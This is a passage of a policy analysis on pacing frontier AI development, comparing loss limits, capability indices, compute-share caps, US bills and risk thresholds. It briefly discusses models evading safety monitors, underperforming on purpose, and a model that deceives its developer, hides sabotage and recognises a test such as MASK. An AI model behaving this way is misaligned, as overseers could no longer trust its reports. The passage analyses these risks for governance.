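Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

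The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss values with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used to estimate the company's acceleration. The figures below appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
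|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable.

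OpenAI's chart supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit on loss would have missed almost all of the progress OpenAI made in that time, because nearly all of it came from post-training and reasoning.

The differences in loss are also small. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms and are measured per token, the typical probability the model gave the correct token was about 40.5% for GPT-4o and 41.6% for GPT-4.5. If the test sample is small, whether a model meets a limit set to the third decimal place could depend on which files OpenAI held out.

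Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. For instance, a company subject to OpenAI's test could remove some of the code from pretraining and train the model on it later. The pretrained model would predict code poorly, but the finished model would write it as well as before.

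Companies usually want high benchmark scores because they attract customers, but a limit based on those scores would give companies a reason to score low. A regulator used to checking whether a model had seen the test answers in training would instead have to look for signs that a company had deliberately lowered the model's score.

The third objection is that companies would adapt to the limit. If only pretraining counted, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.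 Progress might then jump when the limit rose.

These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". A lower bound is still useful as one of several triggers, because crossing the loss limit would be good evidence that a model was very capable. This holds only if nobody treats staying above the limit as evidence of safety.

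### Why 0.90 at OpenAI is not 0.90 at Anthropic

Kaplan also warns that the two companies' losses cannot be compared directly, because each company tests its models on its own code and some code is easier to predict. The same model might have a loss of 0.4 on repetitive configuration files and 1.2 on unusual research code. Different tokenizers also make the losses harder to compare. A common limit of 0.80 would therefore be stricter for one company than for the other.

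According to Faisal, only the shapes of the curves are comparable, meaning when each curve bent and by what factor it steepened. The steepness itself is hard to interpret, because a drop of 0.1 may take more progress on one company's code than on another's.

One remedy is to test every company's models on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters. A company's own code would favour its own models, which have learned from similar code, and public text may already be in the training data, so an outside body could write or collect fresh text in secret. It would need access to each company's pretrained models, including unreleased ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss curve ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, which a limit on released models alone would not have covered,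 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

### A capability index as the limit

According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes tracking three things instead of setting a single loss limit: a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results for models that outsiders can't use. Kaplan would still share loss data.

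An index score does reflect reinforcement learning, but a company can measure it only after training the model. By then the dangerous capability may exist, and a company can hardly promise to stay within a limit if it learns its score only afterwards. It could forecast the score from the loss, but such forecasts are unreliable. In the table, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart.

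The score is also uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That 6.9-point range is slightly wider than the gap between o1 and o3 in Kaplan's figures. If the limit were 155, nobody could be sure whether Gemini 3 Pro exceeded it. The method can also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision meant to give the index better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The revision improves the index for research, but a legal limit would have to specify which version it used, and Anthropic's scores come from its own version.

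The date when progress accelerated can also depend on whether it is measured with an index or a loss curve. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's loss curve bent. On the index, the date also differs by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates back to 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from a later shift to the same reinforcement learning, not from the effect of AI agents on research.

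A pacing rule triggered when the industry's best score began rising faster would have applied to every company in 2024, including Anthropic, whose own rate of improvement had not changed. A rule triggered by each company's own rate would have applied to Anthropic a year or more later, for what may have been the same innovation.

Kaplan's measures are meant to work alongside a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November. After training a new frontier-advancing model, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

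The wait is easy to measure, but someone has to decide which models trigger it. If a new model scores 157 and the previous best scored 154, each with an interval as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, the company could reasonably say that it had not advanced the frontier. It is also unclear when training ends for a model that a company keeps updating.

### Limiting the share of compute that goes to research

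*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power companies use for research that makes models more capable, instead of measuring the results of that research. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. The company would then move compute away from this research and could use it to serve customers or for safety research.

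In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 66% of its compute on capabilities, with 64% going to research and development and 2% to customer conversations that it later uses for training. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and would use it to set up more durable rules.

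The cap covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a company would gain nothing by moving work from one to the other. Like compute thresholds, however, it does not account for better methods, which let a company achieve more with the same chips.

The number of chips a percentage cap allows also depends on the company's total. If a company has the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips and uses 66% of them for capabilities research, a 15% cap cuts that research from 660,000 chips to 150,000. But if the company's total grows to 4.4 million chips, 15% is 660,000 again. The total in the example includes idle chips, which make up 7% of it, so a company could lower its share a little by switching on new machines late. Buying chips only to leave them idle would be expensive, but most AI companies already want to grow quickly to serve more customers, and that growth would raise the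 number of chips the cap allows.

### Where capabilities research ends

The unit is the chip-hour. A company would log the chip-hours used by every job it runs, along with details such as the user, the model and the data. An AI classifier and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. For Dean and Larsen, capabilities work includes any experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models to support these activities.

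They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition", and their wording implies three different boundaries. Compute counts as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Research falls outside that category if its effects on capabilities are "minimal", while internal use of models counts as safety work if it has no "significant" effects on capabilities. Suppose a company spends 12% of its compute on training new models and 6% on studying how models work internally, which occasionally reveals a slightly more efficient way to train them. Its capabilities compute is 18% by the first standard, over a 15% cap, but may be 12% by the other two.

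Many ordinary jobs are borderline because the computation is the same whatever its purpose:

- A company can run a hacking test once to see whether a model is dangerous, or hundreds of times to find out which training recipe works best.
- A coding agent may repair the billing system in the morning and the training software in the afternoon. Dean and Larsen would have the logs link each agent to the research jobs it launches, which should help an auditor separate the two.
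- A classifier that detects harmful answers is a safeguard when it watches users. If the company also uses it to score answers during reinforcement learning, it helps to train the next model.
- A conversation with a customer counts as serving customers unless the company later trains on it or on a paraphrase. If the company discloses its figures every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, and trains on January's conversations in June, January's disclosures will turn out to be wrong.

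Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little, so long as a company can't greatly improve its models with compute outside the capabilities category. This makes sense for a rule meant to slow progress, since wrongly leaving work with trivial effects out of the category would hardly change the pace. But a reviewer has to classify a project before its results are known, and a project expected to have minimal effects may turn out to have large ones.

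To check the boundary between capabilities and non-capabilities work, the main proposal is for the company to publish descriptions of a random sample of projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. The sample might contain 30 projects, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's description.

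Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error within about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could be spending as much as 21%. They worry most about companies misclassifying capabilities work or running it on chips outside the disclosure, because both can happen without any intent to deceive. They recommend including the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or in rules with real penalties.

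Anthropic already uses compute allocation as one of its three public measures of the pace of development, along with the share of research that AI leads and how well people oversee its agents (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Its compute shares could be compared with another company's only if both companies classified items such as safety evaluations and customer data the same way.

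## What would a workable definition look like?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached. As a practical test of this, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that several evaluators with access to the same resources should reach the same answer about the same model.

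Much of the wording in company frameworks would fail that test. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta's framework required safeguards only if a model had every capability a threat scenario needed, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act if it had only some of them. One company could therefore pause a model while another released a very similar one. Each of the main proposals would remove part of the problem.

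| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A standard compute report | Which operations a developer counts, and how | How much compute is dangerous |
| A combined threshold | Gaps in any single measure | How to weigh measures that disagree |
| Test scores set in advance | The result that triggers safeguards | Whether the test resembles the real danger |
| A numerical limit on the probability of harm | How much risk is acceptable | How to estimate the probability |
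| Judgement by an independent body | Who decides | What the body should be deciding |

### A compute report with separate lines

A standard compute report would probably be the easiest to introduce. Casper and colleagues' itemised report would be useful even while legislators disagree about what belongs in the total. Suppose the developer in the running example reported these amounts in units of 10^24 operations: 9.0 for the main run, 0.6 for reinforcement-learning updates, 0.8 for generating the attempts, 2.4 for synthetic data and 1.5 for abandoned runs. A rule that counts only updates to the finished model gives 9.6, the European Commission's general rule gives 12.8, and a rule that counts everything gives 14.3. A regulator could calculate all three totals from one report, and could still use old reports if the rule changed.

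The form would need a method and a margin of error for each line, and someone would have to check it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, unlike the later state laws, also placed duties on companies that provide computing power, whose billing records could help with the checking.

No form helps with a run that a developer hides completely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies this problem for international agreements, and uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of compute below which a policy stops working. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of these chips perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days and 10^25 in 29. To break a treaty limit of 10^25, a country would need to hide such a site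 for only a month. Hidden runs are less of a problem for domestic law, because investigators can question a company's employees and suppliers and examine its accounts.

### Combining measures

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025) would define frontier models by a "combination of thresholds" for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. That phrase doesn't specify whether a model has to cross every threshold or only some of them. If it had to cross them all and the compute threshold were 10^26 operations, a model with top test scores that was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be covered. If crossing one were enough, a university could be covered because its small model did well on a single test.

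The number of users is another possible measure. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User counts are a reasonable measure of how far a faulty product could spread, but they are a poor guide to the danger from models under development, such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, which had no customers.

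These measures may work better in sequence than in a single formula. A low compute threshold could require only a short set of standard tests, and the results could determine whether the heavier duties apply. That would partly answer David Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10^25, which he says is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes. A small developer could afford a few days of testing much more easily than a full safety framework and an annual audit. But the tests would have to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and several of the tests described earlier no longer do.

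### What the federal bills cover

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. The most detailed definitions are in the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. The July text appears to print its compute threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) gives the intended figure of 10^26.

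That figure includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any "other substantial modification". SB 53 instead uses "other material modifications", which it doesn't define. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training compute, and a long second round of pretraining may not change how the company deploys the model. The definition therefore makes little sense for counting compute, though it suits the bill's disclosure duties. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for the term, which might fix the problem.

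The bill also sorts developers by size, using totals for the preceding 36 months:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Officials would recalculate these totals every month, so a fast-growing company could be covered without waiting until the next calendar year, as it would have to in California. The sponsors argue that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators, according to the office of Congressman Obernolte, who introduced the July text. But a company would have to meet both tests, so, as under SB 53, a laboratory that spends billions of investors' money before it earns much would not have to publish a framework.

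The totals include affiliates, which the bill defines as entities that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but adding three words to the definition would rule it out.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up with less revenue would have had no duties. But the draft's definition of catastrophe was broader, because it did not require the harm to arise from a "single incident". The July text moved the revenue test to the higher tiers and restored the single-incident requirement, along with its counting problems.

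Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act in November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier models" without giving a number. Hashim and colleagues quote the later draft, which would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI would choose the measure, so it would face the same problems with loss, capability indices and compute shares as companies' own pacing proposals.

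Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A coverage threshold matters more under such a law than under SB 53, because a developer just above the threshold would have to wait for approval while a competitor just below it could release at once. Both would therefore have a strong reason to dispute the count.

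### Judgement by an independent body

All three bills would take some decisions away from the developer. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also proposes a stronger CAISI, which would be the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, according to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

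In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for independent testing and for binding requirements set by government, "not AI companies". The second request matters because an independent evaluator who applies a company's vague threshold has to invent a meaning for it.

Verifiers might have to invent much of the standard they apply under the July FRONTIER text. They would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable" risk mitigation, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. The mitigation would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits were $3 billion a year, but not if they were $1 billion. A developer could therefore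 justify more danger by finding more customers, although the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The definition also doesn't specify how to compare deaths with money.

Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose a plan with its own benchmarks and methods. The Commerce Department would have to find every element of the plan adequate, but two verifiers with adequate plans could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If developers could choose their verifier, they would have a reason to choose the more lenient one.

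The bill limits this by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A verifier could protect itself by recommending a long list of fixes for every model, leaving the developer to guess which were necessary.

### From a probability of harm to a cut-off

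A numerical risk limit would replace "acceptable" with a figure, such as "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year". Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a cautious way of using such limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would decide how much risk is tolerable, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. Each capability threshold would then have a stated reason, and the company wouldn't have to estimate the chance of disaster again before every release. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

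Here is how the conversion might work, with invented numbers. The extra chance of an attack each year is roughly:

attempts × share that get past safeguards × rise in success rate × share of successes that lead to mass casualties

Suppose 20 people a year seriously try to make a weapon with the model, 10% of them get past its safeguards, and 1% of those who succeed in the laboratory go on to cause mass casualties. If the model raises their laboratory success rate by five percentage points, it adds a 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, chance of mass casualties per year. A company that set its limit at that added risk would set its capability threshold at a five-point increase in laboratory success.

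The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. With 200 attempts the threshold falls to half a point, and with two it rises to 50 points. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates may produce "a very broad plausible range" when a threshold needs a single value. They point to medical devices, for which the US Food and Drug Administration similarly combines the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it harms a patient and the number of patients. But medical regulators can observe malfunctions and count patients, while AI developers have to guess most of the equivalent figures.

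The calculation is still worth publishing because a reader who thinks 200 people would try can use it to see why the five-point threshold is too high for that limit. The reader couldn't do this if the threshold were defined as "significant" help.

Raman and colleagues give guidance for setting limits but do not set red lines themselves. Some of their guidance is definite, such as placing the threshold for models with public weights about halfway to the level of a human expert, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. But they define a "substantial" increase in risk as one "greater than detectable", so whether an increase counts as substantial depends on the size of the study.

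### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published one of the few exact numbers in a safety framework. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI set a condition for deploying a model: it must have a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. xAI uses this to address the risk of losing control of a model.

MASK asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for example by telling it to promote a company whose product has a known fault. MASK counts the answer as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model gave earlier. This method has an advantage over an accuracy test because it separates lying from being wrong.

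The limit is precise, but the choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose a model lies on 450 of 1,000 questions, answers honestly on 350 and evades the other 200. It lies on 45% of all the questions, which is below the limit, but on 56% of the 800 it doesn't evade, which is above it. Sampling error can also change the result, since a measured rate of 49% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%.

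The larger problem is that the benchmark is only loosely related to losing control of a model. Most of the pressure to lie in MASK comes from the people giving the model instructions, so a high score may mean that the model is too obedient. A model that deceived its developer for its own ends, for example by hiding sabotage, could still score 5%, particularly if it recognised the test. The benchmark's definition also doesn't explain why 49% should be tolerable. The number makes the promise easy to check, which is useful, but a company could keep the promise without reducing the risk of losing control.

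### Rewriting "meaningful uplift"

Several company thresholds resemble the clause "Strict safeguards apply if the model gives novices meaningful uplift in creating a known biological weapon." An operational version must specify at least nine things. The figures here are illustrative.

1. The population is adults with one to three years of university study in any science and less than 20 hours of laboratory experience. A physics student therefore counts as a novice.
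2. The task is a fixed sequence of harmless laboratory procedures that stand in for the steps of making a virus, with 12 weeks to finish. The tester keeps the details secret so that developers can't train models on them.
3. The baseline is a randomly chosen group with the internet but no generative AI. The other group also gets the model, with its refusals switched off, and a day's training in how to use it.
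4. The measure is the percentage of people who finish with the model, minus the percentage who finish without it.
5. The cut-off is a rise of ten percentage points.
6. The confidence level is 95%. The model is below the threshold only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below ten points.
7. The tester is a government institute, which registers its analysis in advance. The developer pays a fixed fee and has no say in the design.
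8. The institute reviews the task and the cut-off every 1 March, and each result expires after a year.
9. If the result is unclear, missing or out of date, the safeguards apply.

Raman and colleagues write that a developer could compare the threshold with either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval, and they advise running a larger trial if the interval overlaps the threshold. The sixth item uses the upper end, which gives developers a reason to pay for good trials. If 5% of people succeed unaided, a model that provides no help has a 95% chance of being cleared with about 124 people in each group, while a model that adds three percentage points needs about 320 for the same chance.

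The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models would clear those models under this definition if its tasks and participants are close enough to the ones the definition specifies. If the fourth and fifth items had specified a doubling of the success rate, the result would have been unclear and the ninth item would have required safeguards.

The ten-point cut-off is a judgement about acceptable risk. Under the invented assumptions above, it would mean tolerating a 1 in 500 chance of an attack each year. Someone who finds that risk too high can argue for a lower cut-off, and the argument would at least be about how much risk to accept.

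### A dangerous model that would pass

Now suppose the task is very hard. Two of 400 people succeed without the model and 20 of 400 succeed with it. The rise is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 6.7. The whole interval is below ten points, so the model passes under the new text, even though using it made success ten times as likely. If 1,000 people attempted the real task under similar conditions, access to the model would add about 45 successes. Most people who wrote "meaningful uplift" would have meant to include this model, and an official applying the vague clause would probably have included it.

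The institute could add a second condition, that the interval for the ratio must lie below three. The dangerous model would then need safeguards, but so would a useless one. If two of 400 people succeeded in each group, for example, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 7. On a task this hard, almost every model would need the safeguards, so the trial result would rarely affect the decision. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, unnecessary safeguards seem the better error. A drafter who accepts that error should say so openly, because the ninth item would then determine most outcomes.

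Because trials are slow, the safeguards would also apply to most new models by default until the results came in. The text covers only novices, so a model that greatly helped trained virologists, or ran a laboratory by itself, would need a separate clause with its own population and task.

### Exact rules and open standards

Legal writers call an exact test, such as a speed limit, a rule. They call an open one, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, a standard, which is different from a technical standard. In these terms, "more than 10^26 operations" is a rule and "materially contribute" is a standard.

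The case for rules is that people can know in advance what the law requires. A start-up can compare its planned training run with a number without hiring a lawyer, and a regulator can prove a breach without first arguing in court about what "material" means. Outsiders can also check whether a company has complied. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been much shorter if OpenAI had specified a test and a threshold score for long-range autonomy.

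A rule fails when its number no longer matches its purpose. The uplift text clears a dangerous model because its drafter did not expect the task to be so hard, and SB 53 misses some frontier models because its drafters did not expect training to become so efficient. Companies can also design around a rule. A standard can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever applies it, which in the company frameworks is usually the company itself.

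The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when someone decides what the law requires. Legislators decide this in advance for a rule, while courts and companies decide it case by case for a standard. A rule therefore works better when the same question arises often, and a standard works better when cases are rare and varied.

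That argument partly favours standards for frontier AI, since only a few companies build these models and each generation raises new problems. *Trust but Verify* gives a related reason for waiting: a government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective policy, though one that delays may leave people exposed to serious harm. But courts usually decide what a standard means after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable for careless driving, where courts have decided thousands of cases, but much less so for a disaster that may happen once, before any court has explained what "material" means.

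A threshold may need to be exact only in some parts. Legislators can decide now who is covered, when a test is due, who runs it and what happens if the result is unclear, since these questions come up for every model. It is much harder to specify in advance whether a new safeguard is good enough against a new method of attack. An open standard suits that question better, provided someone other than the developer applies it.

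### A fixed purpose and a changing number

A legislature can write the purpose into law and put the numbers in a technical annex that an agency revises on a schedule. The EU comes close, since the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. California's technology department can only recommend changes.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Department would review the compute and spending thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. The department would also have to choose levels that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As training becomes more efficient, covering those models would often require lower thresholds, which the department could not set.

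The restriction makes more sense if the purpose is to cover only the few most advanced models. The number then has to rise as training runs grow, to keep smaller companies out. But a number meant to cover every model above a given level of danger has to fall as methods improve. One number in an annex can't serve both purposes, so legislators have to choose one purpose or set two thresholds.

Even a threshold that could be lowered might fall too slowly. Suppose training efficiency triples every year. A review every two years, followed by the FRONTIER Act's minimum wait of 180 days, could leave a figure in force for two and a half years. By then, a capability that had needed 10^26 operations would need about 6 × 10^24. The statute could instead lower the threshold by a set factor each year unless the agency published reasons for a different figure, so that delay would no longer favour the companies.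 If that factor were three, however, the threshold would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years. A training run of that size would cost about $5 million at the prices assumed earlier. Many small companies could cross the threshold, so the law would also need a test of company size.

An annex could also define the threshold by comparison with a particular model. An early draft of SB 1047 used a hypothetical model from 2024, which nobody could test. A regulator could instead keep a copy of a real model and apply the threshold to any new model that matches it on a secret set of tests, however little compute the new model used. The developer would learn the result only after training, so a compute threshold would still be needed for early warning. The tests would also need replacing once most new models reached the top score.
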